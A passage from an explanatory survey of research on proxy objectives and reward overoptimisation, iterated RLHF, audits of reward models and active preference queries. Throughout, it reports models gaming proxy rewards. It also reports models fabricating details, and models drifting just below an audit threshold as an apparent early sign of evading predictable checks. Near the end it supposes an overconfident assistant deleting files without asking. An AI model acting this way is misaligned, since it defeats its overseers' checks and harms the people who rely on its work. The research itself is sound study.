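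Marklund and colleagues also prove that a standard way of learning rewards from comparisons can produce this mistake when people's choices reflect what they expect to happen later. They prove severe harm only for the three-state example, which depends on the end being hard to revisit and the means being easy to repeat. Still, the example shows that average accuracy alone isn't enough to judge a proxy safe.

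### The remaining assumptions

Theorem 1 treats the set of attainable outcomes as independent of what people want. In practice, people shape what is possible by fitting circuit breakers, locking doors and passing laws. Marklund and colleagues observe that the state of the world carries information about human preferences, because people have improved it and still do, and because they evolved to need what it contains, such as oxygen. If the same processes make good outcomes easier to reach than bad ones, a proxy can do well with less information. This protection may not last, though, since a system capable enough to rewrite a simulator may also be able to bypass a circuit breaker.

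The bound also applies to a system that finds the best policy for its proxy in an environment it knows. Today's systems are far from this ideal. Developers usually stop training early and then deploy a frozen model, whose settings no longer change. Such a model isn't explicitly optimising an objective while people use it. Marklund and colleagues note the worry that it may behave as if it were, and they leave open the question of when frozen systems are safe.

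Finally, the designer must fix the objective before the system learns about the world. This is why the contingency plan has to be so long. A grid operator who could wait until after the storm would need to compare only the options still available.

### Restraining the optimiser

If the proxy can't be made good enough, the designer can limit how hard the system optimises it. Marklund and colleagues show that, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy specified within that limit gives people more than the contemporary value when optimised to the right degree. They call this result Goldilocks' Law. It requires only that some of the policies that look equally good in advance would turn out better than others.

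The restraint in their proof is a KL penalty, the same kind of penalty that commonly keeps a chatbot close to its original model during RLHF. The system starts from a spread of ordinary policies and pays a cost for moving away from it. The resulting share of each policy is proportional to

(starting share) × e^(λ × proxy score)

where λ is the optimisation pressure.

Suppose the grid agent can choose from 200 policies. Of these, 99 provide good maintenance and are worth 0.8, and another 99 provide ineffective maintenance and are worth 0.2. The proxy scores all 198 correctly. The other two policies loosen the safety thresholds and end in a blackout, so they are worth 0, but the proxy gives them a perfect 1.

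| Pressure λ | Good maintenance | Ineffective maintenance | Loosened thresholds | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1.0% | 0.50 |
| 6 | 91.4% | 2.5% | 6.1% | 0.74 |
| 20 | 47.6% | 0.0% | 52.4% | 0.38 |
| 40 | 1.6% | 0.0% | 98.4% | 0.01 |

Moderate optimisation pressure helps because the proxy scores good maintenance above bad, but strong pressure favours the two policies that the proxy scores wrongly. In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, training that kept systems close to their base policies could avoid the loss, which is consistent with the claim about moderate pressure.

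The right optimisation pressure is hard to find because the proxy score keeps rising, as in the recommender example, and doesn't show when the pressure is too high. Goldilocks' Law guarantees only that a suitable combination exists. Its proof assumes that the proxy is a scaled-down version of the true objective plus random noise, and shows that value begins to rise as λ increases from zero. The gain might be tiny, and a proxy with a consistent bias might not produce it.

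Restraint also deprives people of some of the benefits of a capable system. If one of the 200 policies were a brilliant way to run the grid that nobody had tried, the penalty would discourage it as strongly as the dangerous ones. Early stopping, which limits how long the system can learn from its environment, has the same drawback. Marklund and colleagues view both methods as limiting what the system learns about the world, and describe reducing the risk without losing capability as an open problem.

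### Leaving everything else alone

A designer could instead let the system optimise fully but forbid it to change any attribute the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this removes overoptimisation in their model. The proxy in their Proposition 2 is the true utility function with every omitted attribute fixed at its starting value. As long as those attributes stay fixed, the proxy equals the true utility, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility.

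The recommender example shows how this safety can prevent improvement. The feed starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) and already uses all the available attention and space. With diversity and well-being held at 7, the system has no room to increase revenue or engagement quality, so it can do no better than leave the feed as it is. Utility stays at 16, although a different allocation would give 20. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's analysis, the system can reach the optimum only if the restriction is combined with regular human changes to the proxy.

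It is also hard to tell a system to preserve attributes that nobody has listed. Researchers have therefore tried to limit the system's overall effect on the world, an approach called impact minimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein that penalises a system according to how far the world differs from what it would have been without the system. But a penalty on all change would also count against enormous beneficial changes, such as a cure for a common disease.

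Impact minimisation doesn't make the system responsive to people either. If a rule held a street's noise at its current level, the residents' preferences would make no difference to what the system did, as with the fixed penalty on decibels in the routing example.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that a system could do better by updating its proxy as it works. It could receive feedback on its behaviour, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, or learn what people want from the environment itself. Their theorems do not cover such a system, and the paper leaves to future work the question of when continual updating can avert a catastrophe.

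## How much does it help to keep updating the objective?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model of scarce resources, a person who revises an incomplete proxy objective often enough can keep gaining from the system, provided the system does no needless damage. Repeated rounds of feedback have also reduced overoptimisation in language models, although in those experiments the feedback came from other models rather than people.

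### Regular checks

In the interactive version of the model, a person checks the system at regular intervals. At each check, the person knows the full history of the attributes and either keeps the current proxy, replaces it or switches the system off. The system optimises the latest proxy until the next check. Each proxy can still include only a few attributes, but the person can choose different ones each time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell see every kind of human feedback as following this pattern, because it all carries information that changes what the system optimises.

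An off switch alone doesn't make the system worth using. Suppose the person knows only that the system will raise the proxy, and wants the best result they can be sure of. By Proposition 3, they should switch it off immediately, for a gain of zero. The proof uses a system that raises a mentioned attribute at a rate of ε and lowers an omitted one at a rate of 1/ε. If ε is 0.001 per day, revenue rises by a thousandth of a unit each day while diversity falls by a thousand units. The proxy still rises, so this behaviour fits the objective. However short the interval between checks, a small enough ε leaves people worse off before the next one. In the recommender example, diversity can't fall below zero, which limits the loss but not how quickly it happens.

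### Ruling out needless damage

The system in that proof destroys diversity and gets almost no revenue in return. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude such waste by assuming that optimisation is efficient. An efficient system never moves to a state if another feasible state scores at least as well on the proxy while changing no attribute more and at least one attribute less. It can still reduce diversity, but only as much as its gain in revenue or engagement requires.

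Efficiency is a stronger assumption than it may seem. Suppose a van can reach a customer in 20 minutes by driving past either houses or empty warehouses. Software that minimises travel time could choose either route, but an efficient system would have to choose the warehouse route because it takes the same time and makes less noise for residents. A real optimiser that ignores an attribute may damage it without improving its objective, and the guarantees that follow don't apply to such an optimiser.

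In Theorem 3, the proxy is the true utility function with every attribute fixed at its present value except the J attributes with the highest sensitivities in the current state. If each of these J attributes is strictly more sensitive than all the rest, then within some neighbourhood of the current state, any efficient move that raises the proxy also raises utility.

The proof compares the utility gained by moving resources with the error from treating sensitivities as constant. Efficient optimisation moves resources only from omitted attributes to mentioned ones. Suppose that within some region the mentioned attributes have sensitivities of at least 0.4 and the omitted ones at most 0.1. Each unit of resource moved then adds at least 0.4 to utility and subtracts at most 0.1. The net gain grows in proportion to the distance the system travels, while the error grows with the square of that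 distance, so the gain is larger over a short enough distance.

At the recommender's starting state, revenue and engagement quality are the most sensitive attributes, so the designers' proxy is the one that satisfies Theorem 3. The harm came from keeping that proxy after the state had changed. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1, so no choice of two attributes satisfies the theorem any longer. A person who checks at that moment can switch the system off and keep a utility of 20.

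### How often a person must check

Under Proposition 4, if the system cannot leave the neighbourhood from Theorem 3 in the interval between the person's checks, even at top speed, utility is higher at the end of that interval than at the beginning.

Suppose the recommender moves a distance of 1 per day, where distance is the square root of the summed squares of the changes in the four attributes. If it shifts resources evenly, as before, it reaches (5, 5, 5, 5) after 6.4 days. After 12.9 days it reaches (7, 7, 1, 1), and the whole gain is lost. The table shows what a person would find at the first check.

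| Days until the first check | State | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16.0 |
| 3 | (3.0, 3.0, 6.4, 6.4) | 18.8 |
| 7 | (5.3, 5.3, 4.7, 4.7) | 20.0 |
| 12 | (6.9, 6.9, 1.6, 1.6) | 17.0 |
| 14 | (7.1, 7.1, 0.2, 0.2) | 14.5 |

A weekly check comes when the system is almost at its best point, but by the time of a fortnightly check, people are worse off than when it started. If the system worked twice as fast, a weekly check would come as late as a fortnightly one does here. A company that speeds up its optimiser without reviewing it more often may therefore lose a benefit it used to get. The guarantee is also weak, because it covers only some improvement. On day 12, utility would still be above 16, but most of the gain would already have been lost.

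Replacing the proxy doesn't always repair an overshoot. On day 7, diversity and well-being are slightly scarcer than the other two attributes, so the person might make them the new proxy. If the system then ran for another seven days, it would return to (1, 1, 7, 7) and a utility of 16. To keep any further gain, the person would have to check again within about a day. The safe neighbourhood shrinks as the sensitivities get closer to one another, so near the optimum people have to check more often, slow the system down or switch it off.

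### Combining updates with protection

The timing problem disappears if the system can also keep unmentioned attributes fixed. On its own, this protection froze the recommender at its starting point, but Proposition 5 combines it with regular updates. At each check, the person makes a proxy from the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system keeps all the others fixed.

From (1, 1, 7, 7), the person could first choose revenue and diversity. The system would trade one against the other until both were 5, giving a state of (5, 1, 5, 7) and a utility of 18. The person would then choose engagement quality and well-being, and the same process would lead to (5, 5, 5, 5). Checking late would only lose time, because the proxy equals true utility while the other attributes stay fixed, so the system would not go past the best trade.

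Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to an optimum whenever utility is concave and the resource constraint is convex. Roughly, this means that as an attribute grows, each further gain in it adds no more utility than the last and uses no fewer resources. Each useful trade raises utility, which cannot rise indefinitely. It can stop rising only when no resources are left over and all sensitivities are equal, because otherwise another trade would help. Under the two conditions, such a state is optimal.

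Updating also lets people redirect the system when their wishes change. Suppose that, after the feed has reached (5, 5, 5, 5), users come to value diversity and well-being three times as much. Utility at that point is now 40, and the sensitivities of those two attributes rise from 0.1 to 0.3. Continuing the procedure would move the feed to about (2.2, 2.2, 6.7, 6.7) and raise utility to 44.7. Under the fixed proxy, the same change in users' wishes had no effect on the system's behaviour.

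The person needs far less foresight than the designer in the previous section, because at each check they only have to compare how much a small change in each attribute would matter in the world as it is. But they must judge this accurately, and they must be able to put any attribute into the proxy when it is needed. The model allows this because it limits only how many attributes a proxy can include. In practice, some attributes, such as community well-being, stay hard to measure however often people check. The system must also accept the changes, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell name as a key requirement of the approach.

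### A prediction for language models

In RLHF, the nearest equivalent of a check is collecting new human comparisons of the model's latest answers. This is already normal practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as an ongoing process rather than a one-time algorithm, because developers repeatedly update the preference data and the reward models.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made an early prediction of how much such rounds should help. Estimating human preferences accurately takes many expensive judgements, so the OpenAI researchers replaced human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, known as a gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally,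 they optimised language models against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored their answers.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the language model and its original version, so that d measures how far optimisation has moved it. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

R = d(α − β log d)

where α sets the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly improvement fades and reverses. Now divide the same distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round covers a distance of d/k and contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up k of these gives

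R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain from using k rounds instead of one is therefore βd log k. The table uses natural logarithms with α = 1 and β = 0.4. These values illustrate the shape of the curve and do not come from the experiments.

| Rounds | Gold score at d = 10 | Highest gold score | Distance at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 17.9 |
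| 8 | 9.1 | 14.3 | 35.9 |

With one round, the score peaks at a distance of 4.5 and has fallen by more than half by 10, whereas with four rounds it is still rising at 10. At a given distance, each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount to the score, about 2.8 here, but it also doubles the work of training reward models. The last two columns show that more rounds only delay overoptimisation, since even after four the score falls if the developers push the model beyond a distance of 17.9.

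This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds, since the formula doesn't hold for very short distances. Taken literally, it implies that ever smaller steps would bring unlimited improvement. The prediction could also be too pessimistic, because β might fall if developers kept adding new judgements to the old ones. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more comparisons led to better gold scores.

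The term with α doesn't change with the number of rounds, and Gao and colleagues take this to mean that more rounds cannot remove errors that act like noise. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any increase in the score is then real improvement and half is noise, however many rounds the developers run.

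Further rounds of feedback should help with errors that appear only when a model moves beyond its training data, the kind they associate with β. In Dragan's emoji example, once the language model produces answers full of emojis, people can reject them, and the next reward model can learn from those rejections.

The formula also assumes that the judgements are correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people may choose answers that only appear to be what they want, but their setup leaves this out.

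### A test over four rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds directly. They fine-tuned a language model with 410 million parameters to follow instructions. In each round, it produced two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters chose between them in place of people. They used these choices to train a proxy reward model, with 70 million parameters in the main experiments and 160 million in others, then optimised the language model against the proxy for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, using eight random seeds for nearly every configuration and four seeds for one.

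Anyone who runs RLHF in rounds has to decide what to carry over from one round to the next. Wolf and colleagues compared several options for each of the three parts of the process.

| Part of the process | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements for training the reward model | Latest round only; a sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling gave the highest gold scores |
| Reward to optimise | Latest reward model; the average or minimum score from all of them; a single model with averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
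| Starting point for the language model | The original fine-tuned model; the latest model; a blend | The original was the most reliable |

After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the language model had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms, and 200 nats is a distance d of about 14.) When each round started from the original model, all three ways of handling the judgements kept the gold score positive by the fourth round, even at large distances. The advantage of pooling was clearest between 50 and 200 nats.

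Part of the benefit of pooling must come from having more data, since by the fourth round the reward model had learned from four times as many judgements. But the reward model that used only the latest 1,000 judgements also did much better in the fourth round than in the first. It had the same amount of data in both rounds, so using judgements on recent answers also helped. The experiment doesn't settle whether 4,000 judgements collected over four rounds are better than 4,000 collected at the start.

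Most methods gained little after the third round. Even in the fourth, with pooled judgements, some overoptimisation remained. The average scores from the proxy and the gold reward model had moved close together. But Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of scores, which include the rare, very high scores that influence optimisation most. In every round, these distributions drifted apart again once the language model had moved far enough.

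The comparison of starting points suggests that correction can come too late. When the researchers continued from the latest model, it overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Models that restarted from the original, with judgements sampled in the same way, improved every time. Long optimisation had made the latest model's outputs less varied, so later training had a narrower range of outputs to learn from. Blending the latest model with its own starting point gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had gone most wrong still didn't recover.

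In the formula by Gao and colleagues, each round continues from the last but covers only a fraction of the distance. Wolf and colleagues instead ran full-length rounds, so a model carried over from one round to the next had already been optimised too far before any new judgement arrived. In the terms of Proposition 4, the interval was too long for the speed of optimisation. Their results don't rule out many short rounds working without restarting.

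The theory also did not guarantee that their rounds would converge. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if optimising against it and then retraining it produces the same reward model. Repeated retraining leads to such a model at a predictable rate if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the language model's answers. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, because a slight change in scores can make a very different way of answering score highest.

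The size of the benefit may not carry over to commercial chatbots. The language model was tiny by current standards, and its reward models began with very little data. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. That threshold may not apply here because their models were different, but a weak first reward model would make later rounds look more helpful. The KL penalty was also very light. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a nominally much heavier penalty on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and a fixed reward model. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, but 41% to 66% of the proxy's final gain was not matched by a gain in the gold score. Under such training, new rounds would have less of a decline to prevent, so more of their benefit would have to come from redirecting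 optimisation that raises only the proxy score.

The larger reward model also made the feedback unrealistically good. Its judgments were fixed and consistent, and they were the final measure of whether an answer was good. The experiment shows that a small reward model can follow such a judge more closely through repeated rounds. People get tired, change their minds and contradict themselves, so the 2025 results are better evidence about how reward models learn than about how well people can steer them.

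### When retraining preserves the error

In iterated RLHF, each new reward model trains on answers from the language model. If the language model has learned to exploit an error in the current reward model, its answers may introduce the same error into the next one. Ordinary training raises the current score without accounting for how the answers will change the next reward model. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyse this loop mathematically and argue that the omission can lead to "alignment collapse", in which the language model exploits a weakness in the reward model and retraining then strengthens that weakness.

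They demonstrated this first in a simulation with ten variables, where true utility was highest at one known point. The reward model was a small neural network that learned from only the 50 most recent examples. Standard iterated training moved towards the best point at first, then drifted away. This was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true utility, and a larger one could make standard training work much better. Wolf and colleagues' results fit this pattern, because pooling judgements preserved old evidence and some ways of combining reward models improved greatly at the larger size.

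To counter the loop, Gauthier and colleagues adjust each answer's score for how retraining the reward model would change it. If the model overrates an answer, retraining on that answer should lower its score, so the adjustment lowers it in advance. The simplest practical version compares scores from the last two reward models. If the old model scored an answer at 3.0 and the new one scores it at 2.6, the answer receives an extra penalty, because the fall suggests the score was too high.

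Two versions were tested on a language model with a billion parameters over 500 iterations, with another language model supplying the preferences. A third model judged the results on 817 questions testing truthfulness. The version that consulted the source of preferences while selecting answers beat standard training 440 times and lost 256 times. The version that only compared successive reward models won 242 times and lost 201 times, with 374 ties. So comparing reward models alone helped a little, and additional judgements helped much more. We can't tell from these comparisons whether the standard model had become worse over the 500 iterations.

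Errors can also last for several rounds before feedback removes them. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studies biases that spread because biased answers are often preferred, which teaches the reward model to reward the bias. In each new round, GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 2,560 prompts, and the researchers added these rankings to the earlier data. The bias grew about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, and more slowly in the fourth. The process largely suppressed it only in the fifth round, and doing so somewhat lowered the quality of the answers.

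A developer who stopped after three rounds, when Wolf and colleagues saw most of their gains, would have missed this improvement. Pooling may have contributed to the delay because it kept the biased judgements from the early rounds in the training data. It protects against forgetting, but it also slows the correction of the reward model's mistakes.

### Shorter intervals and better coverage

The resource model implies that people should check a system more often when it optimises quickly. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studies this for a language model with 9 billion parameters. It compares one-off RLHF, in which all judgements concern the original model's answers, with two ways of updating. The periodic version trains new models after every 25,600 judgements, and the online version adjusts the existing models after every 64. The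 researchers report that periodic retraining helps more as the period gets shorter, but that training new models from scratch each time comes to require too much computation, a problem that online updating avoids.

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, even with frequent updates from new judgements. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive amount to every learning signal. Their full method needed fewer than 20,000 judgements to match one-off RLHF with 200,000. Part of this reduction came from choosing more informative pairs of answers to compare, so it doesn't measure the effect of frequent updates alone.

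This is better evidence than the four-round test in terms of scale, but again no people took part. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the choices. The same reward model also judged which model was better, so the result would not reveal any difference between its preferences and those of real people.

Wang and colleagues found some further evidence for frequent checks in an experiment that kept the reward model fixed. During training, they audited a random share of answers, replacing the proxy score with the gold score and adding a penalty if the proxy score was far too high. They varied the audit rate while keeping the expected penalty the same. Auditing 20% of answers instead of 2% raised the trained model's win rate by about 4 percentage points, while rare audits with heavy penalties were hardly better than no audits.

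Wang and colleagues also tried auditing answers that looked suspicious because two proxies disagreed about them. Per audit, this worked no better than auditing at random. Slightly more answers than expected also fell just below the threshold that triggered an audit, which they read as a first sign that a model can learn to avoid a predictable check.

Frequent feedback still corrects only the faults that appear in the answers people see. The prompts in that experiment rarely asked about things that don't exist. When Wang and colleagues asked about 300 invented studies, laws, towns and other items, models trained against one of the proxies made up details at least 97% of the time. Models trained against the other did so far less often, but they also left most ordinary factual questions unanswered. A new round of comparisons on ordinary prompts would quickly expose the unanswered questions but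 would contain few examples of fabrication, so the fabrication could survive many rounds unless somebody, or the system itself, chose to test for it.

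## When should a system ask, and what should it ask?

People usually give feedback on what a system has already done. Residents complain after the vans have woken them, and raters compare answers a chatbot has already written. With a preference query, the system can ask before it acts, and can ask about the specific thing it doesn't know. In the delivery example, the software assigned a 50% probability to residents minding the vans, and used the street for an average gain of one minute per trip. If it could ask first, it would avoid the street when residents minded and save the full four minutes when they didn't, for an average gain of two minutes per trip.

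### What an answer is worth

Let U be the value of an action to a person, and let doing nothing be worth 0. The system doesn't know U, but it has a probability for each value that U might take. If it has to decide now, it will act when the expected value of U is positive and refrain otherwise, so it can expect max(E[U], 0). If it first receives a free and truthful answer, it will act only when U really is positive, so it can expect E[max(U, 0)]. The second quantity is never smaller:

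E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least 0 and at least the average of U. The value of information is the amount by which the average of max(U, 0) exceeds the larger of 0 and the average of U. It is zero only when no possible answer could improve the decision.

Suppose an assistant is about to delete some old files. Deleting them is worth +10 if the owner welcomes it and −100 if the owner still needs them.

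| Chance that the action is unwelcome | Expected value without asking | Expected value with an answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1% | 8.9 | 9.9 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 9.89 | 9.99 | 0.1 |

At a 10% chance of harm, deleting the files has an expected value of −1, so an assistant that couldn't ask would leave them alone. Asking lets it delete them in the nine cases out of ten where the owner agrees. The answer is most valuable when the chance of harm is 1 in 11, where deleting the files and leaving them alone have equal expected value. Below that point, the answer's value falls in proportion to the chance of harm.

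Real questions also take people's time. If an interruption counts as a loss of 0.5, the assistant should ask only when the chance that the action is unwelcome is between 0.5% and 95%. An assistant that grows steadily more confident that its actions are welcome will therefore eventually stop asking.

This is sensible if the confidence is justified. But suppose the assistant puts the chance that its owners object at 0.1% when it is actually 10%. It calculates that an answer is worth 0.1, so it doesn't ask, and its owners lose an average of 1 each time it deletes files. Asking every time would have gained them an average of 8.5, even after subtracting for the interruption. The assistant calculates the value of asking from its own probabilities, as does the machine in the off-switch game (a model of whether a machine lets people switch it off). A system that underestimates the chance of an objection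 can therefore also underestimate the value of asking.

### Choosing an informative comparison

People will answer only so many questions, so researchers have looked for ways to learn as much as possible from each one. Most methods assign a probability to each of several possible objectives and look for the question that will narrow down the possibilities fastest. In 2017 Sadigh and colleagues had an algorithm generate two possible courses of behaviour, called trajectories, and ask a person which was better. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) notes that such a comparison generally carries less information than a demonstration, but is useful when people find a task hard to demonstrate well.

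Sadigh and colleagues chose the comparison that would narrow the set of possible objectives the most. Suppose four objectives remain, all equally likely, and people answer without error. If two favour trajectory A and two favour trajectory B, either answer eliminates half of them. If three favour A and one favours B, the answer might eliminate only one. Twenty even splits would identify one objective from a million.

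People sometimes answer wrongly, so an answer makes an objective less probable without ruling it out. If answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the rule can then favour a useless question. When A and B are practically identical, every objective gives each answer a 50% chance. Either answer therefore halves the weight of every objective, which under the rule is the largest cut a question can guarantee. But the system has learned nothing, because the objectives' probabilities relative to one another haven't changed.

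A different measure, information gain, avoids this problem:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the objective)

H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable something is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. For the even split, the answer is unpredictable beforehand but certain once the objective is known, so the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The three-to-one split gives 0.81 bits. For the identical trajectories, knowing the objective makes the answer no easier to predict, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0.

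Bajgar and colleagues show what can happen without the second term in a study of inverse reinforcement learning, where a system infers an objective by watching an expert act. Their system chooses where the expert starts each demonstration. An earlier rule, from Kweon and others (2023), favours places where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. One of the test grids has a jail square that nobody can leave, so no move there is better than another. The expert moves at random in the jail, and more demonstrations don't make those moves easier to predict. Under the earlier rule, the system kept requesting demonstrations from the jail and learned nothing useful. Two rules based on information gain found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

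To apply the formula, a system draws a sample of objectives from those it considers possible. For each candidate comparison, it calculates how likely each answer would be under each sampled objective, then uses these probabilities to calculate the gain. It asks about the comparison with the highest gain, uses the answer to update the probabilities of the objectives, and repeats the process. This is easy when an objective is a weighted sum of a few features, but a neural reward model has thousands or even billions of parameters, and sampling many plausible versions of it takes a lot of computation.

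*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reduces this burden by letting the network's parameters vary in only 200 directions. The method trains the network briefly on a few answers, records the path the parameters take, and keeps the main directions of that path. A record of how 5,000 parameters vary together needs 25 million numbers, while one for 200 directions needs 40,000. After each new answer, the method updates its estimate once, without retraining on the earlier answers.

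Over 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions each, the method predicted preferences as well as or better than four others. It was about five times as fast as training a group of five networks, and more than 40 times as fast as the slowest alternative. However, a computer generated the answers from the true rewards. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from crowd-sourced annotators, none of the methods predicted them well, which they attribute to differences between the annotators. Better predictions also made little difference to behaviour, since policies trained on the resulting reward models performed about equally well whichever method had chosen the questions.

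### Information that would change a decision

An answer can be informative without being useful. If a robot already avoids lava, learning exactly how much people dislike lava won't change its route. The information gain in bits may be large, but the value of information, as calculated above, is zero.

Bajgar and colleagues therefore propose a rule for gathering information about the robot's possible mistakes. For every state and alternative action, the rule tracks whether the robot's current choice is correct, approximately correct or wrong by more than a set margin. It then picks the starting point from which a demonstration should reveal the most about which of these is true. The aim is a "probably approximately correct" policy, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected return is less than ε below the best possible.

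Their Theorem 1 shows that, as long as no policy meets this standard, there is always some state where one more demonstration provides at least a certain minimum of information. Since the initial uncertainty is finite, the learning must end, and Theorem 2 gives a limit on the expected number of demonstrations:

4 h |A|² (|A| − 1)³ |S| / (δ (1 − e^(−β(1 − γ)ε))²)

Here |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, h a limit on the initial uncertainty, β how reliably the expert chooses well, and γ how heavily later rewards count. For a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations. In a test on a grid that size with two possible starting points, a version of the rule that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the 0.1 standard within 50 demonstrations. On a smaller grid where the robot could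 start anywhere, the new rules did no better than the best earlier one.

The theorem thus guarantees that the system will eventually have asked enough questions, but it doesn't give a realistic estimate of how many that will take. It also assumes that the system knows everything about its environment except the objective, and knows how error-prone the expert is.

### Questions about a written objective

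Designers often already have a reward function and need to find out where it fails. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is setting up an assistant to buy flights. She likes low prices, but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She first tells the assistant to minimise the price, and it picks a $6 flight that she doesn't want. She adds a penalty for stops, the assistant picks a $7 nonstop flight, and she thinks the job is done. Neither choice makes her think of overnight flights, so she adds no penalty for them, and next time the assistant buys one because it is cheaper.

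An earlier method, inverse reward design, treats Alice's reward function only as evidence that it leads to good behaviour in the setting where she tested it. The assistant can then represent its uncertainty about overnight flights but can't resolve it. Mindermann and colleagues add questions, such as asking Alice to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops but weigh price and overnight travel differently. One would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but by choosing the second she reveals that avoiding a night flight is worth the extra $2 to her.

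Questions about options that nobody wants can be useful. Asking for the best of five reward functions has only five possible answers, while comparing them in pairs can establish their full order, which has 120 possibilities. The order of the rest may matter later if the best option becomes unavailable.

The system starts each question with one candidate reward function, then keeps adding whichever candidate most increases the expected information gain until the question has the intended number of options. With 100 candidates and five options, this takes about 500 calculations, compared with 75 million for checking every combination. In the tests, questions built this way were as good as the best of 10,000 random ones.

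People can find it hard to choose between whole reward functions, which may differ in many ways at once. In another version, the system fixes most of the weights and asks Alice to set just one or a few. Mindermann and colleagues imagine her moving a slider and watching how the assistant's choices change.

The experiments used a flight-shopping task and a navigation task, each with 20 features and up to 20 questions. After as few as five answers, even small questions chosen at random led to better behaviour in new situations than the original method did. Actively chosen questions did better still. The answers came from a simulated person who followed the same formula the system used to interpret them. Someone who misread a question or disliked all the options in an unexpected way would be harder to learn from.

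### Removing undeserved confidence

A robot can also become overconfident because of how people teach it. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may focus on keeping the mug away from a laptop and pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot may conclude that people don't mind hot coffee near them. It then has little reason to ask about this, and if it does ask, its first few questions go towards correcting the mistake.

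*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) deals with this before the first question. An existing method detects from the demonstrations which features the person taught well and which they neglected, and uses a language model to pick out the irrelevant ones. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it concluded about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones hardly matter. Because its uncertainty is now about the neglected features, its search for the comparison with the highest information gain finds trajectories that differ in those features. The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on.

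In simulations of a robot arm carrying objects past a stove or a laptop, this method beat the standard way of choosing comparisons by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. These figures compare the true value of the trajectories that the robot ranked highest. The largest gap, 30.8%, came after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at that person. The method can do harm at first. If it wrongly classifies a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards good information that later questions have to replace.

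Telling people what to look at had mixed effects in the simulations. When only one feature had been neglected, the robot's performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The simulated person judged only that feature, so the answers gave the robot no information about how to balance it against the others.

In a study with 12 people, the corrected starting point and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot had learned after ten questions, and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Participants also found questions easier to answer when they came with an explanation. But some wanted to weigh up all the features themselves, and the group did not significantly prefer having explanations. The researchers told participants which four aims the robot should follow and gave the robot a correct list of the neglected features. The results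 therefore show that people can efficiently communicate an assigned objective this way, but not whether the robot could correctly identify what it was missing about people's own preferences.

### Asking which side effects are acceptable

All these methods need reasonable probabilities. In 2018, Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed choosing questions about side effects by minimax regret, which requires no probabilities. Regret is the difference between what a system achieves and what it could have achieved with complete information about what people would allow. The rule selects the question that minimises the largest possible regret.

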